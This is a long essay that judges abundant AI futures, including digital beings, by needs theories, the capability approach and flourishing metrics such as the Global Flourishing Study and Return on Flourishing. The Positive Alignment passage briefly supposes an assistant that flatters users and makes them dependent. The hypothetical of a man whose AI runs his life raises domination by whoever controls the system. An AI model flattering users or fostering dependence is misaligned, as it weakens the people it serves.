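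We could settle most of these cases by following him for a year and counting the people he talks to. But that wouldn't tell us whether his need for affection is met if he feels loved and no other living person cares about him. Max-Neef and colleagues class prostitution as a pseudo-satisfier of affection. They say pseudo-satisfiers usually spread through advertising and other persuasion, which a firm selling subscriptions would have a strong incentive to use. Someone who puts the companion in the same class must think that affection has to come from a being that feels it. A hedonist would say that if he feels loved, his life is missing nothing. If everyone had such a companion, people might stop reporting loneliness in surveys, but the two would still disagree about whether people had the affection they need.

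### Why needs appeal to people who think about distant generations

We can be fairly sure that people in the year 2500 will come to harm without clean water, but we have no idea what music they will like. Economists usually judge how well off people are by what they choose, and people who do not exist yet have not chosen anything. The economist Robert Solow concluded that we should leave our descendants the capacity to be as well off as we are, and that "we do not owe to the future any particular thing". Gough thinks we do, because the conditions for health and autonomy will not change much. For example, we know roughly how many calories people will have to eat, even though we can't predict how they will farm.

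The best-known statement of this idea is in *Our Common Future* (1987), the report of the United Nations' World Commission on Environment and Development, usually called the Brundtland report. It defines sustainable development as meeting today's needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs", and gives "overriding priority" to the essential needs of the world's poor. As Gough complains, it never explains what a need is. A few paragraphs later it adds "aspirations" to needs, which is a much bigger promise, and says that society and culture determine what people perceive as needs.

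Philosophers have since built theories of justice on the same thought. Meyer and Pölzler, in *Basic Needs and Sufficiency* (2022), argue that each generation ought to enable later ones to meet their basic needs, such as drinkable water, food and health care. Views on which everyone should have enough are called *sufficientarianism*. Casal, in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024), explains why even people who reject these views within a generation find them attractive across generations. If there could be more than a billion future people for each person alive now, any principle that adds up benefits might demand enormous sacrifices from us, whereas a duty to leave enough is limited. The economist Herman Daly ranked the basic needs of the present first, then the basic needs of the future, then the luxuries of the present.

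How much this standard requires of us depends on where the threshold is set. According to the magazine Prospect, Rawls held that future people should have enough to keep just institutions going, while Derek Parfit and others thought any such minimum too low and wanted to help the worse off without limit. Schuppert, in *Satisfying Future People's Basic Needs*, keeps a threshold but argues that we should leave future people several ways to meet each need, such as more than one edible crop, so that they can choose.

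As a way of judging the long-run future, the argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who lacks what they need suffers serious harm.
2. Preventing serious harm matters more than satisfying wants.
3. People in the distant future will need much the same things as people need now, although we cannot predict what they will want.
4. Once everyone has what they need, nothing else affects whether the future is good.

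A future is therefore good if everyone in it has what they need. Someone who thinks other things matter too can still draw the weaker conclusion that a future where many people lack what they need has something seriously wrong with it.

The least controversial step is to put avoiding harm ahead of satisfying wants, though the philosopher James Griffin has a counterexample. A group of scholars can have either exercise equipment, which would be good for their health, or an extension to their library, which they want more. It would be odd to insist on the equipment because health is a need and books are not. The example shows that we shouldn't rank goods by whether they appear on a list of needs. But the scholars are presumably not in danger of serious harm without the equipment, and the choice would look different if one of them had a heart condition that only the equipment could treat.

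### Whether society makes needs

The claim that needs stay the same is harder to defend. Within living memory, people have gone from wanting refrigerators and the internet to saying they need them. *Broad, subjective, relative*, by Pölzler and colleagues, reports that ordinary people have a broad, subjective and relative concept of basic needs, so philosophers who treat needs as few and objective can't claim to be just describing common usage.

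Ranking needs also has a worrying political history. Torracinta's *Vibe Goes Down* traces the habit to Victorian economists who were watching a consumer market grow around them. Thomas Banfield wrote in 1844 that satisfying each lower want creates a higher one, and he thought that the highest pleasures, those of nature and art, usually belonged to people who had escaped the lower privations. Others used similar scales to rank whole races. Torracinta thinks these economists mistook the structure of their own society for human nature.

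The usual reply is that needs stay the same while the ways of meeting them, called satisfiers, change. A fridge is one way of keeping food safe, and people needed safe food before there were fridges. Max-Neef and colleagues barely rank needs, so Torracinta's history counts against them much less than against Maslow. But the reply runs into a difficulty that Soper describes in *A Theory of Human Need*, a discussion of Doyal and Gough's book. A very abstract list of needs draws few objections but gives little guidance, and a more detailed list is more likely to present one culture's way of life as everyone's. "Protection" is so broad that someone could claim an arms race provides it. "Appropriate education" is more useful to a minister, but people will disagree about what is appropriate.

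The political philosopher David Miller allows society a larger role. He distinguishes basic needs, which people have in any society, from *societal needs*, which they must meet to live a minimally decent life in their own. Literacy is a societal need in a technologically advanced country. Suppose that in a future society people work, study and vote through brain implants. Someone without an implant would be shut out of nearly everything and would suffer harm, so on Miller's account they would need one. This need would be serious even though it is artificial, and we could not have included it in a list of needs written today.

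Needs that depend on the human body are the safest to project forward, but only as long as people have human bodies. Gough says that his list will apply "until the genetic make-up of *Homo sapiens* changes significantly". This proviso matters little for climate policy over the next century, but it could matter most in a future where people redesign themselves. Max-Neef and colleagues also expect needs to change, at the pace of evolution, which engineers could greatly exceed. They suspect that the need for freedom appeared long after most of the others and that a need for transcendence may yet become universal. They concede that there is little evidence that needs are constant.

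They could also create needs on purpose. Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, counts a desire as a source of morally important needs if the person cannot get rid of it and will suffer if it goes unsatisfied, as with an addiction. If a company designed people who were in agony without its product, those people would truly need the product, and their needs would be met as long as the company kept supplying it. Doyal and Gough could reply that such people have lost some of their autonomy. That seems right, but then the list of needs has to include autonomy, and not everyone agrees that it should.

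### Whether "need" hides an aim

The political theorist Brian Barry thought that a statement about what someone needs always leaves out the aim. "Mary needs a hat" is short for "Mary needs a hat to avoid sunburn", and whether she should get one depends entirely on how much avoiding sunburn matters. If all needs are like that, then calling something a need adds no moral reason to provide it beyond the importance of the aim, and we should be arguing about the aims.

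Wiggins's defenders point out that some needs do not invite the question "what for?", such as a baby's need to have its nappy changed. This is convincing as a point about language, but it leaves open what counts as harm, and people who disagree about what makes a life go well will disagree about harm too. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, considers Wiggins's account inadequate and proposes that to need something is for the expected quality of one's life to depend on it in a certain way. If so, a theory of needs has to draw on a theory of well-being.

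Doyal and Gough try to avoid this by defining harm as whatever stops people from pursuing their aims, without saying which aims are good. This works fairly well for health and basic autonomy, since even someone whose only aim is to obey God has to understand the commandments and decide how to follow them. It works less well for critical autonomy. A religious community might bring up its children never to question its rules, and those children might grow up healthy and competent and pursue the aims they have. If we say they have been harmed, we are relying on the ideal that people should be able to examine their own way of life. This ideal is attractive, but many people have rejected it, so it needs its own argument.

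The lists agree more than this might suggest. Gough cites a review by Sabina Alkire that found 39 lists of the dimensions of human development, and he reports a wide overlap among the nine she focused on. People with very different ideas of a good life can agree that hunger, terror and untreated illness ruin one. The overlap is good evidence about what belongs at the bottom of the scale, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do once people are well above it.

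### When everyone has enough

Casal says that once a hungry stranger has eaten enough, more food brings them no further nutritional benefit. Rawls wrote that a principle that requires only that needs are met has both "a target and a cutoff point". By this standard, a world of great art, deep friendships and scientific discovery is no better than a world of comfortable, free and rather bored people, because everyone's needs are met in both. Karl Marx expected a communist society to distribute goods according to need, but only after it had overcome scarcity, when people would have little reason to argue over who gets what.

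Abundance would not meet every need. Cheap goods do not give people security from their own government or a say in how it is run, so a rich dictatorship could leave people without what they need for decades. Medical needs may also never be fully met, since each new treatment creates a need among the patients it could help. Torracinta notes that John Maynard Keynes distinguished *absolute* needs, which he thought society might satisfy quite soon, from needs for status, which may be insatiable. If something counts as a need only when going without it causes serious harm, most needs for status would not qualify.

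The thresholds for meeting needs can also rise. Doyal and Gough judge health and autonomy by the best level that anyone in the world has reached, or by a higher level if that is materially feasible. If medicine could keep everyone healthy to the age of 200, a woman who died at 90 for lack of it would have had an unmet need. A standard that rises this way still applies however rich society becomes. But it also implies that everyone who has ever lived fell short of what we would then call enough, which makes it harder to see why falling short is always an emergency.

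An unmet need often excuses people from duties they would otherwise have, so a starving man may take another's bread. Casal replies that human need is likewise the most plausible excuse for destroying the environment and harming animals, and that this excuse runs out once everyone has enough. A rich society would then have less freedom to do harm than a poor one. For example, it might have no excuse for factory farming, even if a society facing famine would. This makes the idea of enough useful for judging a wealthy future, although the argument depends on a separate claim that animals and nature matter.

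Most needs theorists can admit that their standard sets only a minimum. Gough says that at this stage his theory does not cover inequalities above the threshold. That position is sensible, but it gives up the claim that only meeting needs affects whether the future is good. Another reason to give up that claim is that if people peacefully stopped having children and humanity died out, nobody would be left with an unmet need. Anyone who thinks something would have been lost must appeal to a value other than need.

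### The verdict on the common-sense utopia

The common-sense utopia passes most of the test easily. Its peace and abundance meet the needs for subsistence and protection. Its inhabitants can join whichever culture suits them, so they have at least one part of critical autonomy, the ability to leave a culture.

The digital beings' happiness doesn't show that their needs are met. Gough distinguishes serious harm from unhappiness, and beings designed to be content could still lack something they need. He would want to know whether they can organize to change the rules, which Forethought doesn't specify. If they have aims of their own and people own them, they lack autonomy, and the utopia doesn't meet the needs of a population that might be larger than the human one.

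If its inhabitants govern themselves and own nobody, the utopia fully meets this standard. A much duller version with a tenth of the people and half the joy would also meet it, as long as everyone's needs were met.

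## Judging a future by what people are able to do and be

A government could meet all its people's needs and still leave them little say in how they live. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore judge a society by what each person is able to do and be. They developed this idea, the capability approach, largely to think about poverty and the treatment of women. If machines come to do most things for people, the gap between having a good life and being able to choose one could widen.

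### What people have and how they live

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, compares two poor men. One has a higher income and eats more, but he has a faster metabolism and a parasite, so he is more undernourished and has a worse life than the other man. Sen concludes that a standard of living consists of functionings (the life a person leads) and capabilities (the lives really open to them), rather than income or goods.

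*Conversion factors* determine how much functioning a person can get from the same goods. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) distinguishes personal factors such as metabolism and the ability to read, social factors such as gender roles, and environmental factors such as climate. A bicycle is much more useful in the Netherlands than in a desert. Social factors can also make the same capability cost more in a richer place. Sen's example, borrowed from Adam Smith, is the ability to appear in public without shame, because the clothes and shoes this requires depend on local custom.

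This way of judging would still work if prices collapsed and GDP with them, as Altman expects. GDP was already a poor guide in Sen's comparison of China and India. The World Bank's figures for GNP, a similar measure, implied that India had been much richer per head than China in 1960, which no other account supported. It was easier to compare how people lived in the early 1980s, when life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and over two thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians. But China had also had a major famine around 1960, and its citizens had less access to news. Sen would rather be "vaguely right" than "precisely wrong", so he reports all of this without combining it into a single measure.

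### Fasting, starving and options nobody takes

Suppose two people are equally undernourished, one because he is fasting for his religion and the other because she has no food. Their nutritional functioning is the same, but only he has the capability to be well nourished. Sen thinks that looking only at their bodies misses an important difference between their lives.

Sen makes a similar point about options that a person would not take. Suppose you can live in any of four ways and you choose one. If the other three disappear, you carry on exactly as before, yet he says it is "not absurd" to think that your standard of living has fallen. Part of the loss is practical, since you might have changed your mind. He also thinks having alternatives is valuable in itself, though how valuable depends on how good they are.

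Nussbaum (2011) concludes in *The Central Capabilities* that governments should make adults able to be healthy and then leave them to decide whether to be. She calls a person's trained abilities *internal* capabilities, and those abilities together with circumstances in which the person can use them *combined* capabilities. A country that teaches its citizens to argue about politics and then censors the newspapers has given them the internal capability for political speech without the combined one. Nussbaum admits that capabilities would be pointless if nobody ever used them.

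### Why contentment is not enough

People who have been badly treated often learn to expect little. This is Sen's main objection to the simpler test of asking people whether they are happy or have what they want. He describes someone who is poor, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made content. A hedonist, judging only by feelings, has to say this person is doing well. Asking about desires doesn't help much, because people tend to stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. A desire that has shrunk or shifted in this way is an *adaptive preference*.

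Adapting is often sensible, though. A man of fifty who no longer hopes to play football for Brazil has also adjusted his desires to his prospects, and we don't think of him as a victim. To distinguish him from a girl who has given up on going to school, we need an independent view of which opportunities matter and which of those society could have provided. So adaptive preferences are a good reason not to rely on satisfaction alone, but they don't show what to use instead.

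Utilitarians often call this kind of argument paternalistic, since it seems to overrule people about their own lives. Sen replies that being happy with something, wanting it and valuing it are different. Someone may value an education, fail to get one, and learn to be happy without it. If we say he is missing something, he will agree. For Sen, the question of paternalism arises only when we reject the person's own evaluation of his life.

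This is a good reply as long as the person's values are intact. If they have narrowed too, Sen has to appeal to what the person would value "on serious and fearless reflection", which nobody can observe. Nussbaum (2014) adds that the presence of capabilities in a society keeps people from forming pessimistic adaptive preferences and encourages them to hope. If she is right, we should trust the contentment of people with many real options more than that of people with few.

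### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities. In each case, the person must be able to do or be the following:

1. *Life*: live to a normal age.
2. *Bodily health*: be healthy, well fed and adequately housed.
3. *Bodily integrity*: move about freely, be safe from violence, and make their own choices about sex and having children.
4. *Senses, imagination and thought*: use an educated mind, with freedom of speech and religion.
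5. *Emotions*: love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear stunting their emotional life.
6. *Practical reason*: form their own idea of a good life and plan for it.
7. *Affiliation*: live with other people, care about them, and have them treat the person as an equal.
8. *Other species*: live in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. *Play*: laugh and enjoy recreation.
10. *Control over one's environment*: take part in politics, own property, and seek work on equal terms with others.

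In Nussbaum's view, a just society brings every citizen up to a threshold in all ten capabilities. Neither money nor more of one capability can make up for a shortfall in another. Someone who is comfortable, well fed and safe but cannot practise her religion still has a claim against her government. Poor parents may have to keep a child out of school because they need the child's wages, and a government may have to set priorities for a time, but Nussbaum still counts any shortfall as a failure of justice. In a society with abundant wealth, governments could rarely blame a shortfall on a lack of resources.

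Nussbaum chooses the items by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She admits that dignity is a vague idea that gets its content from its connections with other ideas, such as respect. She also leaves the thresholds vague, for each society to specify. That is reasonable for a constitution, but it makes the list harder to use for judging distant societies, because they would set the thresholds they are judged by.

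### Why Sen has no list

Sen has never endorsed a list like this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, he argues that no list is complete, because any list should be open to revision. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, attributes his refusal to respect for democratic discussion, and argues that without a list he has too little to say about justice. Some freedoms are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and others are bad, such as a factory's freedom to pollute. We can't sort them by what people would pay to keep them, because some motorcyclists would pay a good deal to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay very little for the right to vote.

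Sen replied at a conference in 2001 that freedom is always good in itself but people can use it badly, as men can use their strength to beat women. This did not satisfy Nussbaum, who thought some freedoms are unjust in themselves. For example, an employer has no harmless way to use the freedom to reject applicants for being Black.

Nussbaum is right that "more freedom" is not a usable goal until someone specifies which freedoms matter. But Sen can specify them for each comparison, as he did with China and India, and Nussbaum accepts that comparisons do not need a fixed list. Their approaches mostly serve different purposes. We can use Nussbaum's to judge whether a future is good enough, and Sen's to judge whether one future is better than another, even if we can't say whether either is good enough.

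### When help from AI is a real benefit

The philosopher Bernard Williams asked what counts as a capability in the first place. New technology makes his question more pressing, because almost any gadget lets its owner do something new. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, answer it for AI with a formal model. What a person achieves, *b*, depends on their resources *x*, the conditions of their society *s*, their own characteristics *c*, such as eyesight and skills, and the way *f* in which they choose to use what they have:

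b = f(x; s, c)

A person's freedom, *Q*, is the set of all the lives open to them in this way. Their *real freedom* is the subset of lives in *Q* that meet the thresholds for all the basic capabilities. London and Heidari also identify the best lives in *Q* by the person's own considered values. A life is among the best if no other life in *Q* is at least as good in every respect the person cares about and better in at least one.

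An AI system that only adds options to *Q* gives a weak benefit. For example, a smart speaker lets people start music without reaching for their phones, a minor convenience for most of them. A system gives a meaningful benefit if it improves someone's real freedom or the best lives open to them. London and Heidari's example is an older person in the early stages of cognitive decline who enjoys cooking. A system that helped her plan meals, buy the right ingredients and follow the steps could let her go on cooking and living independently.

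London and Heidari also say an interaction is permissible only if it meets two conditions. It must leave the person at least one possible life above all the thresholds. For each of the best lives open to them before, it must also leave one that is at least as good by their own values. Suppose a son installs a monitoring system in his mother's home because he cares most about her safety. If she cares more about her privacy, he may have taken away the life she most wanted. London and Heidari allow people to override someone's choice in rare cases, for example to pull a distracted friend off the wrong train when there is no time to explain.

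Ratti and Graves focus more on who can benefit. They discuss an algorithm, widely used in American health care, that used spending on patients' care to estimate how ill they were. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get treatment, so the designers had in effect assumed a conversion factor, the ability to get treatment, that many patients lacked. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti 2025) describes a 2019 United Nations roadmap that applies similar thinking to countries' infrastructure, data, human capabilities and laws.

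Technology can also change what people think a capability is. Ratti and Graves give the example of social media, which have altered people's ideas of personal relationships and, along with them, of affiliation. If people came to regard talking to a chatbot as friendship, surveys might show affiliation improving. Perhaps only the meaning of the word would have changed, or perhaps people would have discovered a new kind of friendship. To tell which, we would need a description of affiliation that did not change with the technology. Nussbaum's description includes showing concern for other human beings, which nobody can do by talking only to a machine.

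### Enhanced people and later generations

Human enhancement changes *c*, the person's own characteristics. If a man can no longer climb the stairs in his house, he could get stronger legs, a stairlift, or a flat in a town that builds more homes without stairs. London and Heidari say it is always an ethical question whether to change the person, their resources or their society. Changing the person may be the wrong choice even when it works best. If employers came to expect people to work twenty hours a day, a drug that made this bearable would increase what workers could do, but it would also make the demand harder to refuse.

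Enhancement can also mean that people need more to keep the capabilities they already have, for the reason Smith gave about clothes. Someone with an ordinary memory could do less with it in a society where most people had perfect memories.

Sen applied the approach to later generations in a 2004 essay on the spotted owl. He argued that we may have good reasons to save these owls even if our standard of living doesn't depend on them. He therefore wanted sustainable development to preserve people's freedoms as well as their living standards, so that future people would be at least as free as we are to act on what they value. By this standard, leaving our descendants machines that meet their needs would not be enough. If we left them excellent AI doctors and nobody who understood medicine, they might be healthier than we are but much less able to decide how to be treated.

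### A man whose AI does everything

Suppose a man of forty has depended since childhood on an AI system that runs his life very well. It adjusts his medication through an implant, tells him whatever he wants to know, and arranges dinners with people he likes. He has health, knowledge and company. But he never learned to look after himself, find anything out or make a friend, and he has no way to turn the system off or refuse what it provides.

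He can't manage unaided, but that alone doesn't show that something is wrong. Hardly anyone can do much unaided, and a short-sighted woman who needs glasses to read is still able to read. Nussbaum even allows a guardian to vote for someone with a severe cognitive disability. If the man could direct the system, he would be able to be healthy in much the same way as people who rely on doctors and pharmacies.

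The more serious loss is that he can't refuse. He is healthy in the way that Sen's starving woman is hungry, because he has no other option. An off switch would not help much if he fell ill within a week of using it, since freedom depends on how good the alternatives are. He would also need human doctors, or a chance to learn what he has missed. Nussbaum notes that people can lose abilities they have no opportunity to use, so even someone who could at first live without such a system might lose that ability.

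London and Heidari's two conditions may give different answers here. The man is plausibly below the threshold for control over his environment, and if no life above it is open to him, the system fails the first condition. It also fails the second if he would like to run his own life, but passes if he cares only about being healthy, informed and in company. London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed, so their model doesn't account for the system having brought him up to hold these values. They point out that anyone who relies on AI for essential things is vulnerable to its faults. Whoever controls the system could also use it to steer him towards their own ends, which London and Heidari call domination.

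A hedonist would see no loss as long as the system kept working and the man felt good. On a preference view, he has lost something only if he would want to do more for himself if he were well informed. An objective-list theorist could say that he has knowledge and perhaps friendship but very little achievement. Doyal and Gough count autonomy as a basic need, so they would agree with Nussbaum that he is badly off if he can't form aims and act on them.

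It is harder to say how badly off he is. Most people would probably prefer his life to that of a free man who dies at forty-five of an untreated disease. Nussbaum's threshold rule does not support that preference, because each man lacks something that nothing else can make up for. The rule helps stop governments from trading away people's rights but is less useful for choosing between two bad outcomes.

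### Whose list, and whose ideal

The philosopher Alison Jaggar criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That worry is fair for any list that a professor proposes for the whole world. In *Introducing the Capabilities Approach*, Levine replies that people who dislike an item can say why, whereas having no list avoids the main moral questions. Nussbaum invites such objections and has revised the list herself. She also points out that for centuries people did not see a wife's right to refuse sex as crucial. A list from 1800 would probably have left that right out, so today's list probably has gaps too, and a society that made it permanent would keep those gaps.

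Someone might also object that the list imposes one ideal of life on everyone. Nussbaum's main reply is that she asks governments to provide capabilities, without requiring anyone to use them. For example, the Amish think it wrong to take part in politics, so compulsory voting would violate their beliefs, but they can still support the right to vote.

This answers much of the objection, though Nussbaum does require some things. She accepts compulsory schooling for children and would ban slavery even where people agreed to it by contract. Her account of practical reason includes being able to reflect critically on one's own life. So she does hold an ideal, that people should direct their own lives. This is close to the ideal behind Doyal and Gough's critical autonomy, and it rules out far fewer ways of living than an ideal that also specified what people should do with their freedom.

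### If human nature changes

Redesigning human beings would not by itself make Nussbaum's list wrong if, as she says, she does not derive it from human nature. People are born with a capacity for cruelty, and nobody thinks a child is worse off for never developing it. Most children could also learn to whistle "Yankee Doodle" while standing on their heads, but that ability isn't important enough to protect. We can learn from human nature what people could become, but we still have to decide which of those things are valuable.

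Parts of Nussbaum's list of capabilities would be hard to apply to digital people. A digital person does not need food, and a "normal" lifespan means little for someone who can make backups. The broader headings, such as affiliation and practical reason, would be easier to apply. Nussbaum thinks they are a reasonable starting point for animals too, but for animals she relies more on describing what each species can actually do.

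London and Heidari let the thresholds vary with a person's characteristics, so that a profound disability does not make it impossible to treat someone justly. Applied to designed workers, this method could go badly wrong, because a company could lower what it owed them by making them incapable of wanting or understanding politics. To prevent this, the theory would also need a rule for which kinds of beings it is acceptable to create, which Nussbaum's list was not meant to provide.

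### Ranking futures in which everyone has enough

Nussbaum's theory offers little further guidance once everyone is above every threshold. She limits it to basic justice because giving a full account of what is valuable would mean taking sides between religions and philosophies. London and Heidari suggest that above the thresholds we should generally assess changes by each person's own life plan. That works for individuals, but it does not give us a way to compare societies whose members have different plans.

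Sen's method can rank some of these futures. Suppose we score three of them out of ten for health and for political control. The first gets 9 and 6, the second 7 and 8, and the third 7 and 6. The third is the worst whatever positive weights we use, because each of the others equals it on one score and beats it on the other. Comparing the first two requires only rough weights. If health has weight *w* and political control has the rest, the first future scores 6 + 3*w* and the second 8 − *w*, so the first is better whenever *w* is more than one half. People who disagree about whether *w* should be 0.6 or 0.8 can still agree that the first future is better. If their estimates run from 0.4 to 0.6, the method can't rank the two.

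Sen is happy to leave such cases unranked, and remarks that there is "no great failure in the inability to babble". His method therefore can't produce the percentages that Forethought wants, which require every pair of futures to be comparable. We would also need a separate view about how many people there should be, because his method alone rates a billion people and a hundred billion people with the same capabilities equally.

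### The verdict on the common-sense utopia

The inhabitants of the common-sense utopia seem to do very well on most of Nussbaum's list. They are allowed to do almost anything that does not harm others, but being allowed to do something does not make a person able to do it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* contrasts capabilities with merely formal rights. We would need to know whether the inhabitants still learn enough to use their freedom, and whether someone who turned down the machines' help could live decently.

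The tenth item is the most doubtful, because Forethought doesn't say who governs. If a kind and competent AI ran everything and nobody could replace it, the inhabitants would have no real control over their political environment. On Nussbaum's view, their society would then be less than fully just, however happy they were.

If the inhabitants govern themselves and could live in other ways, Nussbaum's theory gives no reason to prefer their world to any other that passes its test. But Sen counts happiness as one of the things that make a life go well, so he would rank the utopia above a world whose people had the same opportunities but less joy. He could do this without deciding how much joy is worth.

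## Measuring flourishing on several dimensions

Sen was willing to leave some futures unranked, but a manager deciding whether to automate two thousand jobs usually has to choose, as does a finance minister with one budget for an AI project and a hospital. Researchers, many of them at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, have tried to give such people a measure that covers several parts of life. In August 2026 two papers from the programme proposed flourishing as a main standard of success for AI and for the economies that might follow it.

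### Twelve questions in 22 countries

Tyler VanderWeele, the epidemiologist who directs the programme, defines flourishing as how close someone is to "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", including their community and surroundings. Nobody can measure all aspects of a life, so he starts with five domains: happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships. He chose them because almost everyone wants them and values them for their own sake. He adds financial security as a sixth because it helps people keep the other five.

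People answer two questions in each domain on a scale from 0 to 10. For relationships, they say how content they are with their friendships and whether their relationships are as satisfying as they would want. One character question asks whether they always act to promote good, even in difficult situations. The flourishing index is the unweighted average of the twelve answers.

For the Global Flourishing Study, the polling company Gallup asked 202,898 people in 22 countries these questions and many others, mostly during 2023. It plans to return to the same people every year for five years. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. National averages ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia, with the United States at 7.11. Across the countries, adults under 50 averaged about 7.0 and people over 80 averaged 7.4. Earlier research,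 mostly on life satisfaction, had found young adults doing better than the middle-aged. People who went to religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, compared with 6.86 for those who never went.

People in richer countries tended to report less meaning in their lives, which is the most relevant finding for a very rich future. VanderWeele and colleagues suspect that the decline of religion in rich countries explains much of this, and they do not claim that wealth causes it. They also warn against ranking countries by their average scores, since translation and habits of answering differ. Japan's low scores probably do not come only from a habit of choosing middling numbers, because they also appeared on yes-or-no questions.

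Following the same people over time would help separate causes from coincidences, but many people drop out. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort update*, report that 62% of the original participants answered the second survey, with rates ranging from 24% in Hong Kong to about 90% in mainland China, which joined the study late. Researchers can give more weight to respondents who resemble those who left, but this works only if they know what sets those people apart. If people stopped answering because their lives were going badly, the remaining answers would make the whole group seem better off than it is. Padgett and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

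### From measuring people to judging AI

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to aim directly at flourishing. The group includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They define positive alignment as developing AI systems that stay safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users and communities choose for themselves. They compare present safety work to psychology when it mostly studied mental illness. An assistant could, for example, refuse every dangerous request but still flatter its users and leave them less able to think.

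They judge an assistant by whether it builds users' skills or makes users dependent on it. Someone who uses it to write a difficult letter should become better at writing such letters, or at least at judging them. Researchers would have to follow users for months to measure this, but most existing tests only assess single answers.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such test, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions. The best of the 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100, though all of those models are now out of date. The benchmark covers VanderWeele's six domains plus faith and spirituality. VanderWeele treats belonging to a religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a component of it, so a benchmark that followed him more closely might have ranked the models differently. The benchmark also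 grades only the models' answers, so a model could score well for its advice about friendship without helping anyone make friends.

Laukkonen and colleagues concede that flourishing is "currently poorly-defined" and that many people will find any particular account of it disappointing or even harmful. They want users to set the goals. For example, if a man asks his AI assistant to talk him out of gambling, it may try to do so when he later wants to gamble, because he authorised it. They leave open what an assistant should do when it judges that someone's wishes are bad for them but the person never asked for help.

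### Flourishing Metrics and Return on Flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, give formulas for measuring flourishing on six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Spiritual well-being includes meaning, hope and moral orientation, with or without religion, and planetary well-being includes climate and biodiversity. They consider surveys alone too slow for companies that are adopting AI quickly, so they add records such as sickness absence, volunteering rates and air quality.

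The flourishing of one person, *i*, is

F_i = f(PW, EW, FW, RW, SW, PLW)

where the six terms are that person's physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, in that order. Together they form the *state vector*, which is simply a list of six scores. The function *f* combines them into one number. (This F has nothing to do with the F for Forethought's Flourishing.) The flourishing of a whole society is

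F = ω_1F_1 + ω_2F_2 + … + ω_NF_N

where *N* is the number of people and each ω is the weight on one person's flourishing. A government that cared most about the worst off would give them larger weights. Ruan and colleagues also write the total by dimension:

F = ω_1PW + ω_2EW + ω_3FW + ω_4RW + ω_5SW + ω_6PLW

Here PW and the other five terms are scores for the whole society, and the ωs are weights on the six dimensions and add up to 1. The paper does not specify what the weights on people add up to, so the formula leaves the main question of population ethics unanswered. If every person has a weight of 1, a society with twice as many equally good lives scores twice as high, but if the weights on people add up to 1, it scores the same.

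*Return on Flourishing* is modelled on a financial return:

RoF = ΔF ÷ C = (F_{t+1} − F_t) ÷ C_t

ΔF is the change in flourishing between time *t* and the next measurement, and *C* is the resources invested. Suppose average flourishing at a firm falls from 7.0 to 6.9 after it adopts a new AI system, but would have fallen to 6.6 without the system. The formula gives a negative return, although the system left average flourishing 0.3 higher than it would have been. Elsewhere in the paper, Ruan and colleagues ask for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which gives the right answer.

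The ratio also becomes less useful as resources become cheap. If *C* is close to zero, almost any improvement has an enormous return, and a tiny benefit that costs nothing ranks above a huge one that costs a little. Someone judging an abundant future would learn more from the size of ΔF.

Finally, they propose that an AI system should maximise

R = αΠ + βF

where *R* is the system's objective, Π is profit, output or whatever else it now pursues, and α and β are weights. As goods become abundant, they expect β to approach 1, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim. That follows only if α shrinks at the same time.

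### Two societies with the same average

In a weighted sum, gains in some dimensions can make up for a disaster in another. The following example uses four imaginary societies and VanderWeele's six domains, equally weighted, to illustrate how much the method of combining scores matters. The threshold is 4 in every domain. The geometric mean, which Hilliard and colleagues use, is the sixth root of the product of the six scores.

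| Society | Relationships | Each of the other five | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Meets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Yes |
| Brill | 0.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.2 | No |
| Corran | 3.9 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.5 | No |
| Dunmore | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Yes |

Ashby and Brill have the same arithmetic mean, though people in Brill are rich, healthy and almost friendless. Ashby's geometric mean is much higher, but even with this measure, high scores can partly offset a low one. If Brill's friendship score stayed the same and its other five scores rose to 10, its geometric mean would be 6.1, higher than that of a society that scored 6 on everything.

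The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If Brill's relationship score fell from 0.5 to 0.05, a change that a survey could hardly detect, its geometric mean would drop from 5.2 to 3.5. The result also depends on how the answers are numbered. If the same answers were numbered from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, Brill's geometric mean would be 86% of Ashby's rather than 74%. That matters because nobody has shown that a 0 on these questions means a complete absence of what they measure.

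A threshold avoids those problems, but if it is the only test, Dunmore is acceptable and Corran is not, even though most people would surely rather live in Corran.

Any of these methods can also hide a bad distribution. Suppose half the people in a society score 10 on relationships and 0 on money, and the other half the reverse. The society averages 5 on both, which looks balanced. If we instead take each person's geometric mean before averaging across people, everyone scores 0.

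Ruan and colleagues keep the weighted sum but add safeguards. They would normally approve an AI project only if its total return is positive compared with not doing it, no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance, and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under different weights and measures, and the project must do at least as well as any feasible alternative.

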